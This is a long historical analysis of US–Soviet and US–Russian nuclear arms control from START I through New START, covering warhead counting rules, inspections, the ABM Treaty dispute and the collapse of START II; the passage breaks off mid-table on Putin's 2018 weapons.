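In START I, a "warhead" was an accounting unit, and inspectors called the physical object on a missile a "reentry vehicle." Each existing type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992) lists three for a Minuteman III, four for an SS-17 and ten for an American Peacekeeper. Every launcher in service counted as loaded, so a country could not reduce its total by temporarily removing missiles from their silos.

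A new type of missile was counted as carrying as many warheads as the largest number of reentry vehicles it had released, or practised releasing, in a test flight. Under this rule, which came from SALT II, a country could test a large missile with only two reentry vehicles and add more later, so the negotiators also set a minimum. This was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms each would count as at least four warheads (440 divided by 100, rounded down).

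Each country could also lower the number of warheads counted on some existing missiles by removing some of them, which was known as downloading. This was cheaper than scrapping missiles but made it easier to exceed the limits later by putting warheads back. The treaty let each country download at most 1,250 warheads and prohibited downloading heavy ICBMs. If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, it generally had to destroy the platform that had held them and fit a smaller one. The Soviet Union used 896 of its 1,250 on the SS-N-18 submarine missile, which it said it had already reduced from seven warheads to three.

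The counted totals differed most from the real numbers for bombers. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, whatever its load. For example, a hypothetical force of 100 ten-warhead missiles and 50 bombers with 16 bombs each would carry 1,800 weapons but count as 1,050 warheads.

| | Warheads carried | Accountable warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with 10 warheads each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
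| 50 bombers with 16 bombs each | 800 | 50 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,050 |

The country could exploit the rule by replacing ten missiles with 100 more bombers. Its accountable total would stay at 1,050, but its missiles and bombers would carry 3,300 warheads, nearly twice as many as before. Its delivery vehicles would also increase from 150 to 240, so the limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles restricted how many missiles either country could replace this way, as did the price of bombers.

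Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, which crews can release far from the target's air defences, counted for more. An American one counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. This discount covered only the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers, and any beyond that would count at full capacity. It could leave up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons uncounted. If the 50 bombers in the example were American and carried 16 cruise missiles each, they would count as 500 warheads.

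The United States had pushed for these discounts. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, it argued that bombers are slower than missiles, can be recalled, and have to get past air defences, which no treaty limited. The discounts fitted the US theory of stability, and they also favoured the US arsenal, which had the stronger bomber force.

As a result, the official reductions were much larger than the actual ones. Accountable warheads would fall by 43 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* puts the cut in real long-range warheads at only 15 and 25 per cent, and adds that the numbers of some kinds of weapon would probably rise. Missile warheads would fall more, by 40 and 48 per cent, and the missile counts were much closer to the number of warheads the missiles carried.

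### Inspections, notifications and telemetry

START I kept the earlier treaties' verification by national technical means but added a detailed data exchange, which inspectors could check on the ground. Each country declared the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of its weapons, then notified the other of changes, movements, test flights and eliminations. These notifications went through special communication centres in the two capitals, and the recipient had to acknowledge each one within an hour.

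The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition.

| Inspection or exhibition | What it checked |
|---|---|
| Baseline data, data update and new facility inspections | Whether a site held the numbers and types of weapon declared for it |
| Reentry vehicle inspections | Whether a deployed missile carried more reentry vehicles than its assigned number |
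| Suspect-site inspections | Whether a plant was secretly assembling mobile ICBMs |
| Post-exercise dispersal inspections | Whether a base had more mobile missiles than declared after an exercise |
| Conversion or elimination inspections | Whether a country had really converted or destroyed a weapon |
| Close-out and formerly declared facility inspections | Whether a closed site had stopped its work, and whether it later resumed |
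| Technical, distinguishability and heavy bomber exhibitions | Whether weapons matched their descriptions, and whether inspectors could tell similar types apart |

The reentry vehicle inspections made a limit on warheads much more credible. Inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the objects on its front end, which the host could cover to hide their design. They did not have to open every missile, because a country that put too many warheads on some of its missiles would risk discovery at each visit. The inspections did not include stored warheads, which the treaty did not limit.

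Article VI of START I set further rules for mobile missiles. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. They could leave only for routine movements, relocations or dispersals. Each missile had its own identification mark. Up to seven times a year, either country could ask the other to display mobile launchers or bombers in the open at chosen bases, so that satellites could count them. American inspectors could monitor the plants that assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk and the SS-24 at Pavlograd, and Soviet inspectors could monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, that built part of the Peacekeeper.

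These rules required mobile missiles to be recorded from the time they left the factory. To build a hidden force, a country would have needed a secret factory, secret bases and crews who never trained in view of satellites. The rules also let the missiles disperse in a crisis, so they remained hard to attack even though they were easier to count in peacetime.

START I replaced SALT II's vague rule on telemetry with a much stricter one, so the two countries no longer had to argue over which signals mattered for verification. During a test flight, each country had to broadcast all the measurements it made on board. It could not encrypt or jam the signals, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery instead. After the flight, it had to hand over tapes of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty allowed exceptions for up to eleven test flights a year.

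Baker found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or their successor, New START. There were few known attempts at serious violations, and the verification systems detected all of them. A successful secret violation would not appear in this record, but the treaties made cheating harder by checking the same weapons in several ways. An extra missile might escape one satellite, but it would also have to be left out of the declarations and get past the inspectors.

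### The Soviet statement on the ABM Treaty

The Soviet Union had long wanted to make cuts in offensive weapons conditional on the ABM Treaty. Nazarkin, a Soviet negotiator at START, recalls that Moscow first proposed that both countries promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years, then shortened the period to ten at Reykjavik. It never obtained such a promise. START I mentions the ABM Treaty only once, where the preamble cites the commitment to continue talks on offensive weapons.

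On 13 June 1991, seven weeks before START I was signed, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Aleksei Obukhov, and the American ambassador to the talks, Linton Brooks, exchanged statements on its link to the ABM Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) reproduces both. The Soviet side said that START I could be "effective and viable only under conditions of compliance with" the ABM Treaty. It added that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or a material breach of it, would be among the extraordinary events that could justify leaving START I.

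In its statement, the United States accepted that it could not restrict the Soviet right to withdraw from START I if Moscow believed its supreme interests were at risk. But it said that it could fully exercise its rights under the ABM Treaty without giving Moscow a reason to withdraw, and that Soviet claims about a future American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty were "without legal or military foundation". It added that changes to the ABM Treaty that both countries agreed to would be no reason to question START I. The two officials did not discuss the statements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*.

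In 1972, Gerard Smith had threatened US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty if talks on offensive weapons failed, whereas Moscow was now threatening to withdraw from the treaty on offensive weapons if the United States abandoned the limits on defences.

Moscow had a sound military reason for linking warhead cuts to limits on missile defences. A defence that could stop 500 warheads would stop about 5 per cent of the Soviet missile warheads of 1990, but 10 per cent of the 4,900 allowed under START I. The more the Soviet Union cut its forces, the more it had to rely on limits on American defences.

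### The withdrawals of 1991

START I left out several kinds of nuclear weapon, including the Soviet Backfire bomber. Moscow instead promised to keep no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, and not to give them intercontinental range. The treaty also did not limit warhead production or most of the spares, as The Washington Post noted.

The two countries argued longer over nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. The Soviet Union wanted to limit them in the treaty, but the United States said they were not strategic weapons and that nobody could verify a limit. They compromised on annual declarations of planned deployments, with a ceiling of 880 longer-range missiles each, more than the United States had or intended to build. The declarations were only politically binding, so either government could abandon them without breaking international law.

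Two months later, most of this argument lost its practical importance. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush worried about who would control the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet republics. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and destroy their warheads. It would also remove all tactical nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles, from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures in early October. Both countries expected to declare zero deployed nuclear cruise missiles at sea once the withdrawals were complete.

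The two presidents did not negotiate a text, seek ratification or arrange inspections, so they could act much faster than the START delegations had. According to US government totals, the American stockpile, counting warheads of every range, fell from 19,008 in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, before START I entered into force.

The same informality left no way to check what the other side had done. For example, the United States could see that Soviet ships no longer carried certain weapons, but had no right to inspect the sites where those weapons were now stored. Either government could also reverse its decision. The withdrawals worked best where both militaries had little use left for the weapons and where Washington worried more about their loss or theft than about a Soviet attack. These conditions did not apply to the ICBMs and submarines that both countries still relied on for deterrence.

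### START II and the ban on MIRVed ICBMs

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All four became parties to START I, and all except Russia promised to give up the weapons on their territory. The treaty entered into force in December 1994.

Washington and Moscow negotiated deeper cuts in the meantime. START I had taken nine years to negotiate, but Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed on the outline of START II in June 1992 and signed the treaty on 3 January 1993. It would have reduced each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads by 2003. The *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), submitted to the U.S. Senate, gives the limits for the treaty's two phases.

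| | First phase (seven years after START I entered into force) | By 1 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| All deployed strategic warheads | 4,250 | 3,500 |
| On submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,750 |
| On MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
| On heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |

The treaty's main innovation was to ban ICBMs with more than one warhead. The ban was meant to remove the incentive to strike first created by silo-based MIRVs, while letting both countries keep single-warhead missiles in silos.

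Russia would have had to destroy all its SS-18s. It could have kept 90 of their silos for smaller, single-warhead missiles if it made the silos unable to launch an SS-18 by pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitting a ring near the top, too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through. American inspectors could have checked the work. Russia could also have kept 105 of its 170 SS-19s if it reduced them from six warheads to one.

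START II also ended the large discount for bombers. Each bomber would count as the number of nuclear weapons it was equipped to carry, so the 50 bombers in the earlier example would count as 800 warheads instead of 50. The cut from START I's 6,000 warheads to 3,500 was therefore larger in practice than the two limits suggest, although each country could exempt up to 100 bombers by assigning them to conventional missions.

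The United States made a large concession on submarines, giving up half of the warheads it had planned to deploy there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. It could do this by loading four warheads instead of eight on each missile in its 18 Trident submarines. With 24 missiles per submarine, that came to 1,728 warheads, just below the limit.

The ban on land-based MIRVs fell much more heavily on Russia. In September 1990 about 70 per cent of Soviet ballistic missile warheads were on ICBMs, compared with about 30 per cent of American ones. The United States could keep MIRVs at sea, where it was strongest, while Russia would have to scrap its most powerful missiles and, to stay near the ceiling, pay for new single-warhead ones. The treaty's terms on reusing silos were meant to reduce this cost.

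The United States could also undo its reductions more easily than Russia could. It could return its submarines to full strength just by putting 1,728 stored warheads back on existing missiles. Russia could not return SS-18s to silos it had partly filled with concrete, and it would no longer have the missiles. START II never took effect, but these inequalities gave its Russian opponents strong arguments even before the dispute over missile defence revived.

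## 1993–2002: the end of the ABM Treaty

When Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, Moscow was more open to missile defence than at any time since 1972. In October 1991 Gorbachev had offered to discuss an American proposal for non-nuclear ABM systems. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), from Podvig's Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces research project, Moscow had never before agreed to discuss a system that would violate the treaty. The new Russian government was also interested at first in developing defences with the United States. By June 2002, however, the United States had withdrawn from the treaty against Russian wishes, and START II had collapsed without taking effect.

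### The Soviet successors and the Gulf War

After the Soviet Union dissolved, it was unclear which states, if any, the ABM Treaty still bound. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) lists early-warning radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and an interceptor test range in Kazakhstan. If Russia alone inherited the treaty, all of these would be on foreign soil, contrary to the treaty's rules on where such equipment could be located.

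President Bill Clinton's administration wanted to keep the treaty and began talks on succession in late 1993. The resulting memorandum made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joint successors to the Soviet Union. They would share one ABM site and treat their combined territory as a single country for the rules on radars. Some members of Congress preferred to let the treaty lapse, since the United States could then build whatever defences it liked. Others feared that the four successors would vote together against any change the United States wanted.

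During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired dozens of Scuds, short-range missiles of Soviet design, at Israel and at the American-led forces in Saudi Arabia. American Patriot air-defence batteries had limited success against them. The attacks increased American interest in theatre missile defences, which protect troops or a region from missiles of shorter range than an ICBM. The ABM Treaty did not limit such defences, but Article VI prohibited giving them the capability to counter strategic missiles.

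### Separating theatre defences from strategic ones

The ABM Treaty did not define a strategic missile. The Interim Agreement of 1972 had covered a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By that standard, the treaty might restrict any defence against a missile with a longer range, such as China's CSS-2, which could fly 3,500 kilometres. American officials wanted theatre defences that could stop such missiles.

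They proposed using the target's speed to draw the line. A missile has to go faster to fly farther, so the CSS-2 reaches about 5 kilometres per second and a modern strategic missile at least 7. A warhead covers 100 kilometres in 20 seconds at the lower speed and in about 14 seconds at the higher one. The faster warhead is harder to stop, but an interceptor designed for the slower one might still have some chance against it.

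Under the American proposal, an interceptor would count as an ABM weapon only if tests had shown it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia objected that a system might be able to stop strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. Russia wanted to lower the threshold to 3 kilometres per second and apply the same limit to the interceptor's own speed, since a faster interceptor can protect a larger area. The US Army's main theatre interceptor, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, would have met that speed limit, but the Navy was considering interceptors of 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second that would have exceeded it.

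Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main points at Helsinki in March 1997, and their governments signed the agreements on 26 September.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest target range allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Basing in space | Counted as faster interceptors | Banned |
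| If tests stay within these limits | The ABM Treaty does not apply | Each country decides whether its system complies with the ABM Treaty |

These limits were fairly easy to check, because each country could watch the other's tests. But what an interceptor could do in a war also depended on its sensors and location. An interceptor on a ship in the Persian Gulf might threaten only regional missiles, but near a Russian submarine base it might be able to attack strategic ones. Russia therefore sought limits on the number and location of theatre defences and on sensors in space. The United States refused, but both countries promised that their theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to the other's strategic forces.

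The agreements never took effect because the US Senate never voted on them. The Clinton administration had argued that the president could approve the succession memorandum alone, but the Senate attached a condition to another treaty, forcing the administration to promise a vote. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the ABM Treaty and made clear that the agreements would fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*, the administration held them back partly because it feared that the Senate would use a rejection to abolish the ABM Treaty.

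### The Rumsfeld Commission and the plan for Alaska

In July 1998 the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which Congress had created, gave opponents of the treaty a stronger argument. Known as the Rumsfeld Commission after its chairman, former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, it had nine members, including Garwin, who had co-written the 1968 critique of missile defence. In the executive summary of its report, the commission concluded unanimously that North Korea and Iran could "inflict major destruction on the U.S." within about five years of deciding to acquire ballistic missiles, while Iraq would need ten. The United States might not learn of such a decision for several years and could have "little or no warning" before a country deployed the weapons.

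The Joint Chiefs disagreed with the commission. Their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote in a letter of 24 August, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*, that they remained confident of getting the necessary warning if a hostile state developed its own ICBM. On 31 August, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. It failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but American intelligence had expected only two stages, and many commentators saw the launch as proof that the commission was right.

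In *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, checked the forecast in the summer of 2003 and found that none of the new missile states had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. He argued that the commission had underestimated how hard it is to build a multi-stage missile, guide it accurately and get a warhead back through the atmosphere intact. The lack of tests did not disprove the commission's estimate, because it had counted five years from a country's decision to acquire an ICBM, not from 1998. But the commission had also described North Korea and Iran as already pursuing missiles that could reach the United States, which led many readers to think the five years had begun. North Korea tested an ICBM in 2017.

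In January 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty to allow a limited national defence. It planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop an attack by perhaps 20 missiles, and might later expand to as many as 250. The treaty allowed neither a nationwide defence nor a site in Alaska.

Russian officials doubted the system would stay small. Igor Sergeyev, the defence minister, said its strength would depend less on the number of interceptors than on the sensors that found targets and distinguished warheads from decoys. Once these sensors were working, the United States could add interceptors quickly. The negotiators of 1972 had restricted large radars for much the same reason.

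The Russian arsenal was also shrinking, and analysts expected it to fall below 1,500 warheads within a decade. If an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of a force of 1,500, Russia would have 150 warheads left, and 100 interceptors that could each stop one warhead with a probability of 0.7 would stop 70 of them. The Soviet Union had declared 9,416 missile warheads in 1990. If a tenth of those had survived a first strike, the same interceptors would have stopped 70 out of about 940. The Clinton administration replied that its system could not cope with the number of missiles Russia would have even after the decline. That was true of a full Russian attack, but Russian planners were worried about how many warheads they would have left to retaliate with after a first strike.

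Russia refused to amend the treaty. On 1 September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, after interceptors had missed their targets in two of three tests.

### How Russia tied START II to the ABM Treaty

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, delayed its vote for years. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) shows that many objections had little to do with missile defence. The treaty required Russia to scrap its MIRVed ICBMs, the core of its strategic force. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, estimated that Russia would then need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the treaty's ceiling, costing $40 billion to $50 billion. Critics also calculated that the United States could keep 2,000 warheads in storage and put them back on its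 missiles if the treaty broke down.

Supporters of START II answered the argument about cost by saying that Russia's ageing forces would shrink with or without the treaty, and that only a treaty would make the United States reduce too. Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet the objections at Helsinki in 1997. They moved the deadline for the cuts from the beginning of 2003 to the end of 2007, by which time many of the Russian missiles would have been due for retirement anyway. They also agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads each in a later treaty, START III, so that Russia would not need to build hundreds of missiles to match the United States.

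The Duma still did not vote. Its members were quarrelling with Yeltsin over other matters, and fewer than 50 of the 450 deputies came to a meeting on the treaty in June 1998. The Duma postponed the debate after American and British air strikes on Iraq that December, and again when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Many deputies also resented NATO's expansion into central and eastern Europe.

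Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin, supported START II, and elections in December 1999 had weakened its Communist opponents. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. Before the vote, Putin warned that if the United States destroyed the ABM Treaty, Russia would withdraw from "the whole system of treaties" on strategic and conventional weapons (Bleek 2000, *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*).

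The deputies wrote the connection into the ratification law, which the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* reproduces. Article 2 listed American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the events that would entitle Russia to leave START II. Article 9 immediately prevented Russia from completing ratification until the United States had ratified both the new deadline and the 1997 agreements on missile defence.

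Clinton had been waiting to send these agreements to the Senate until the Duma acted. The Duma had now acted, but START II could take effect only if the Senate approved them, and many Republicans were opposed. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) noted in April that Senate opponents of the ABM Treaty had vowed to defeat them. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that Helms announced on 26 April that his committee would consider no arms agreement with Russia before the November elections.

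Under the Duma's conditions, Russia could approve START II without having to scrap any missiles until the Senate acted. Bleek reports that the vote still eased criticism of Russia at an international conference on nuclear non-proliferation and put pressure on Washington.

### The American withdrawal

George W. Bush, who became president in January 2001, wanted a much larger programme than Clinton's, with defences on land, at sea and possibly in space. His administration tried to persuade Russia to withdraw jointly from the ABM Treaty, but Putin refused. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal.

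The administration argued that the treaty belonged to a hostile relationship that no longer existed, and that the United States needed protection from other countries. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary and a former member of the Rumsfeld Commission, made this case in June 2002 in an article in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002). He named North Korea and Iran as the main threats and wrote that the treaty had prevented the United States from developing suitable defences against them or working on such defences with its allies. Bush added that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown how much the world had changed since the Cold War, although the attackers had used airliners, which a missile defence could not have stopped.

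The treaty blocked much of what the administration wanted to do. It banned tests of sea-based and airborne ABM systems, and the Pentagon was working on ship-based interceptors and an aircraft-mounted laser. But it allowed tests of fixed land-based interceptors, which were the furthest along in development. PBS (2001) reported that one of these had intercepted an intercontinental missile in the latest test, while the treaty was still in force.

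Even some supporters of a limited defence thought the decision premature. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, accepted that such a defence might eventually require the United States to leave the treaty, but argued that testing of even the most mature parts was "still in its infancy", so it was too early to decide whether to deploy them. Russian officials thought the threat was exaggerated. Sergeyev argued that poor countries would struggle to build ICBMs and that fear of retaliation would deter them from using any they did build, as it had deterred the Soviet Union and the United States. The administration was less confident that deterrence would work against such governments.

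Putin called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had effective ways to overcome missile defences. He did not carry out his April 2000 threat to leave the whole system of treaties. Russia also kept to START I, although the Soviet Union had formally said in 1991 that American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could be a reason to leave START I.

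The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The Arms Control Association suggested that Russia's reaction was mild partly because Moscow did not expect the United States to deploy a national missile defence soon. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental organisation, reported that Sergei Ivanov, who had replaced Sergeyev as defence minister, said there was no need to retaliate because the American system existed "in virtual space, not in reality". Moscow also wanted good relations with Washington and a formal agreement on further cuts. The two presidents had signed such an agreement, the Moscow Treaty, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect.

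### Why START II failed

On 14 June Russia announced that START II no longer bound it. Under international law, a country that signs a treaty must not undermine its purpose before it takes effect, and Russia now considered itself free of this obligation. Its foreign ministry blamed the American withdrawal and the failure to ratify the 1997 agreements. The Arms Control Association called the announcement "more symbolic than substantive", since START II had never been in force and the Moscow Treaty had already replaced it in practice.

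Most of the delay in ratifying START II before 2000 had causes other than missile defence. The Duma received the treaty in 1995, nearly four years before Clinton announced that he would seek changes to the ABM Treaty. In 1996 a report for the Communist deputies warned of an American nationwide defence, but cost, the loss of MIRVed missiles, NATO's expansion and the quarrel with Yeltsin were at least as important. Without the new deadline and the promise of START III, START II might well have failed in the Duma even if the United States had given up missile defence.

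After April 2000 the dispute over missile defence was decisive for START II. Putin had won the Duma's vote on the treaty despite the other objections, and the main legal obstacle was now the set of agreements that the US Senate would not approve. START II had already been stuck for more than a year when Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal removed any remaining chance of meeting the Duma's conditions.

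The Russian objections were also connected. MIRVed ICBMs were a cheap way to get past interceptors, so giving them up would be riskier for Russia if the United States built a national defence, and Russia could not afford enough single-warhead missiles to replace them. The prospect of an American defence therefore made terms that many deputies already disliked look worse.

### What each side predicted

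The withdrawal was an unusually clear test of the theory behind the ABM Treaty, because both sides had made specific predictions. The table lists the main predictions, most of them from the Congressional Research Service's account of the Russian reaction and the documents collected by the Acronym Institute.

| Who made the prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Sergeyev, before the withdrawal | A limited American defence would be the first step towards a global system aimed mainly at Russia and China |
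| Other Russian officials, before the withdrawal | Russia would leave a range of arms treaties and might put several warheads on its new ICBMs |
| Alexander Pikayev, a Russian analyst, before the withdrawal | China would have to enlarge its missile force significantly, which might lead Russia to leave the INF Treaty |
| Putin, December 2001 | The withdrawal would not threaten Russia's security |
| Wolfowitz, June 2002 | There would be no arms race with Russia; interceptor silos in Alaska would be complete in 2004, and the first sea-based interceptors might follow in 2004–2005 |
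| Congressional Research Service, June 2002 | Russia would probably have fewer than 1,000 ICBM warheads by the end of the decade, down from more than 3,500, even if it left START I |

Some of the Russian predictions were also threats, meant to change American policy or turn European governments against it. If Russia did not carry out a threat, it might have been bluffing rather than mistaken about the effects of missile defence. Putin's assurance of December 2001 also had a political purpose, since he had failed to save the treaty and had little to gain by telling Russians they were now in danger.

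Wolfowitz's prediction is hard to test by counting warheads, because the Congressional Research Service expected Russia's total to fall for lack of money whatever the United States did. A better test would be whether Russia spent its limited funds on weapons designed to get past missile defences, and whether it refused further cuts because of those defences. Any such response was likely to be slow, since in 2002 Russia was building fewer than ten new ICBMs a year and the United States had not yet finished the silos for its interceptors.

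## 2002–2026: warhead caps without limits on missile defence

Moscow had long argued that it could not safely cut its offensive weapons unless the United States limited its defences. After June 2002 no treaty limited those defences, but both countries kept reducing their arsenals. They agreed on new warhead caps in 2002 and 2010, and met the 2010 caps in February 2018. Those caps, the last in force, expired in February 2026, while the United States was developing interceptors for use in orbit.

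### The Moscow Treaty

George W. Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. Each country promised to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. The treaty, about a page long, did not define a strategic warhead, set a counting rule or limit missiles and bombers. It also let Russia keep the MIRVed ICBMs that START II would have banned. The ceiling applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, so either country could lawfully have exceeded it before or after that day.

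*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) points out that the treaty added no verification of its own. The two governments relied on START I's inspections and data exchanges until START I expired on 5 December 2009. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told Congress the following June that without a new treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing".

Both countries reduced their forces anyway. By the US government's count, its stockpile of warheads of every type fell from 10,457 in 2002 to 5,066 in 2010, although the treaty did not limit the stockpile. The Bush administration wanted fewer weapons but also wanted to be free to change its mind. A one-page treaty was enough for cuts that both governments already intended to make, but it would have helped little if one of them had started to doubt the other.

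### New START and counting by actual loading

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave each country seven years to meet three limits, set out in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010).

| What the treaty limited | Maximum for each country |
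|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 |

The limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and submarine tubes ready for spare missiles.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, instead of assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads as START I had. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can each hold ten warheads but carry only four, and 50 bombers that can each carry 16 bombs.

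| | Could carry | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles, four warheads on each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 50 bombers | 800 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,050 | 450 |

The new rule described the missile force more accurately and gave a country credit for removing warheads even if it kept the missiles. It also left room for breakout, because the country in the example could add 600 warheads to its existing missiles without building anything except possibly the warheads.

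The new rule depended on inspections, and each country could make up to 18 a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where the inspectors could choose a missile and check whether it carried the number of re-entry vehicles the host had declared. The other eight covered non-deployed weapons, conversions and eliminations.

A few random inspections are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If the country in the example secretly filled ten of its 100 missiles, it would gain 60 warheads. Inspectors who examined ten missiles at random over a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the filled missiles (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the country filled all 100, the first inspection would reveal the violation.

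The rule for bombers was much less accurate. That is why the independent estimate of 1,670 deployed American warheads at the start of 2026, which includes weapons stored at bomber bases, exceeded the treaty's limit. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that the rule made the cuts look larger than they were. The Obama administration advertised a reduction of about 30 per cent, measured from the Moscow Treaty's upper figure of 2,200. Measured from the lower figure of 1,700, the reduction was less than 9 per cent, and a country could achieve even that by counting its bomber weapons differently.

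The two governments' declarations also show that the limits required much more of the United States than of Russia.

| | United States, February 2011 | United States, February 2018 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| Accountable warheads | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |

Russia was below both limits when the treaty took effect, because it had been retiring Soviet missiles faster than it could replace them. The treaty gave the United States the right to inspect Russian forces and capped their later growth.

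The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after Republicans led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan to modernise American weapons. The administration promised to spend an average of $8.5 billion a year on the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, but Kyl still voted against the treaty.

### What New START said about missile defence

Russia wanted New START to recognise that cuts in offensive weapons depended on limits to defences. According to globalaffairs.ru, the site of a Russian foreign policy journal, Obama agreed in London in April 2009 to wording that acknowledged the connection. The treaty's preamble recognises an "interrelationship" between the two kinds of weapon that "will become more important as strategic nuclear arms are reduced". It also records that "current" defences did not undermine either country's offensive forces, which left Russia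 free to object to future ones.

An American fact sheet, *Ballistic Missile Defense and New START Treaty*, emphasised that the preamble did not bind either government. The only binding rule on defences was in Article V, which barred both countries from putting interceptors in launchers built for ICBMs or SLBMs, and from putting ICBMs or SLBMs in launchers built for interceptors. It is hard to tell from satellite images whether a converted silo holds an interceptor or an ICBM, so conversions would have made the launcher count less reliable. The rule exempted five silos that the United States had already converted at Vandenberg, in California. Patrick O'Reilly, the general in charge of American missile defence, told Congress that his agency had never planned to convert any more there.

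Each country also issued a statement on missile defence (U.S. government, 2010). Russia said that the treaty could be viable only if there was "no qualitative or quantitative build-up" in American missile defences. It added that a build-up that threatened its strategic forces would be one of the extraordinary events that justified withdrawal. The United States replied that its defences were "not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia" and that it would keep improving them.

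Moscow had made a very similar threat in 1991 but did not carry it out when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it did not carry out this one either. The United States increased its long-range interceptors from 30 in 2010 to 44 in 2017 and opened a missile defence site in Romania in 2016. Russia protested but remained in New START, probably because 44 interceptors could do little against its arsenal and because it valued the limits on American forces.

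### Putin's new weapons

On 1 March 2018, less than a month after both countries had met New START's limits, Putin showed the Russian parliament four new strategic weapons. He presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and said that nobody had listened to Russia's objections. American interceptors in Alaska and California are designed to collide with warheads coasting through space, and each of the four weapons was meant to avoid that kind of defence.

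| Weapon | How it would get past American defences | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | Carries many warheads and decoys, and could approach over the South Pole | Covered |
| Avangard, a glider launched by an ICBM | Steers through the upper atmosphere at very high speed | Covered, through the missile that launches it |
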